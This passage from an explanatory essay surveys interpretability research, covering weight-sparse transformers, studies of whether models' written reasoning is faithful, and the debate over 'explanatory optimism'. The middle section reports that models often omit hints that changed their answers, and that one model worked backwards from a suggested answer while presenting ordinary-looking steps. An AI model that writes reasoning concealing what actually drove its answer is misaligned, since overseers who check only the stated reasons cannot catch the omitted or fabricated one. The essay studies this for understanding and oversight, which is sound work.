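Another approach is to train a model that is easier to trace from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They trained these models on Python code and isolated the parts needed for simple tasks. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the part of the model that does this, one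 signal shows where a quotation mark occurs and another shows whether it is single or double. Attention then copies the kind of mark to the end of the text.

For tasks like this, the parts that a sparse model needed were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. However, sparse models need far more computation to reach the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Making models easier to understand in this way therefore means giving up some of what they could know.

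### Whether written reasoning fills the gap

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is far easier to read than an attribution graph, and it covers long problems that the graphs can't handle. If it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, much of the tracing is unnecessary.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or an answer hidden in the data that came with the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time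 and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These figures apply to cases in which a hint changed the answer. Reasoning about ordinary questions, which have no planted hint, may be more or less faithful. But the test shows that a reader can't assume the written reasons include the one that determined the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation along with a suggested answer, and traced the internal computation that produced an intermediate value. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer and made up a value that would lead to it, although its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

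A reader can still catch this by redoing the intermediate calculation, which will show that the value is wrong even if she doesn't know where it came from. An argument that passes such checks is sound even if the model wrote it after reaching its answer, just as the account of carrying the 1 is sound. But she can't check a reason that the model left out. If a model gives three true reasons for a plan but omits the harmful one behind its choice, she could check all three and still approve the plan. Written reasoning can therefore justify many answers, but it is a poor substitute for tracing when someone needs to know why a model chose one plan over another.

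### Explanatory optimism

The gaps in the graphs may come from poor tools, which researchers can improve, or from models using concepts that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability depends on the second possibility being rare. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise to new cases, given plenty of time, memory aids and good explanations. The strong form covers everything important for such a network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it.

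Understanding how a model works requires more than a rule that reproduces its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. Column addition gives the same total as Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 and 59, but it is not a faithful explanation of how the model adds them, because no step in the model carries a 1.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that research of this kind needs at least the weak form of the principle, but they don't argue that the principle is true. They ask others to define the terms precisely and then prove or refute it. Still, parts of their paper suggest a case for it. A network that only memorised its training data would fail on new cases, so one that succeeds must have picked up some regularity in the world. Any regularity can be described more briefly than by listing all the cases, and people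 have often managed to understand such descriptions, as they did for the small network that adds on a circle. Grandmasters also seem to have learnt some of AlphaZero's ideas, which suggests that people can come to understand some unfamiliar concepts.

The paper also draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people are universal explainers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Similarly, a mind that can understand explanations at all might be able to understand any comparable mind's explanations.

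This argument, like the one from the extended Church–Turing thesis, sets no useful limit on how long understanding would take. A short description may also be unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a compressed file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

The term "alien concepts" refers to concepts that affect a model's behaviour but that nobody could translate into human terms. Such concepts are hard to identify with confidence. One candidate is the unidentified cue that models use to predict race from heavily filtered X-rays, but researchers may not have found the right description yet.

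Successful traces can't show how rare alien concepts are, because researchers publish the graphs they understand, and an alien concept would most likely end up in an error term or a vaguely labeled feature. People can also misunderstand a feature without realizing it. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the lookup feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the total ends in 5", because of the text that followed it in their examples. They were able to correct the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when the feature was active. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a similar mistake about a refusal feature could easily go unnoticed.

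The evidence so far supports a modest version of the principle, that people can understand some of the algorithms in large models, but not yet the claim that they can understand most of them. The principle also has little bearing on arbitrary facts, which a network can store without any general method.

Even if the strong form were true, people would still need to justify the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to believe a model's claim because of what its internal explanation contains, rather than because the model has usually been right. This works for the Austin answer, since each traced step is a fact about Texas that people can look up. It works less well for the retinal photographs, because even researchers who fully understood a network's rule for recognising a man's eye would have to test it on patients.
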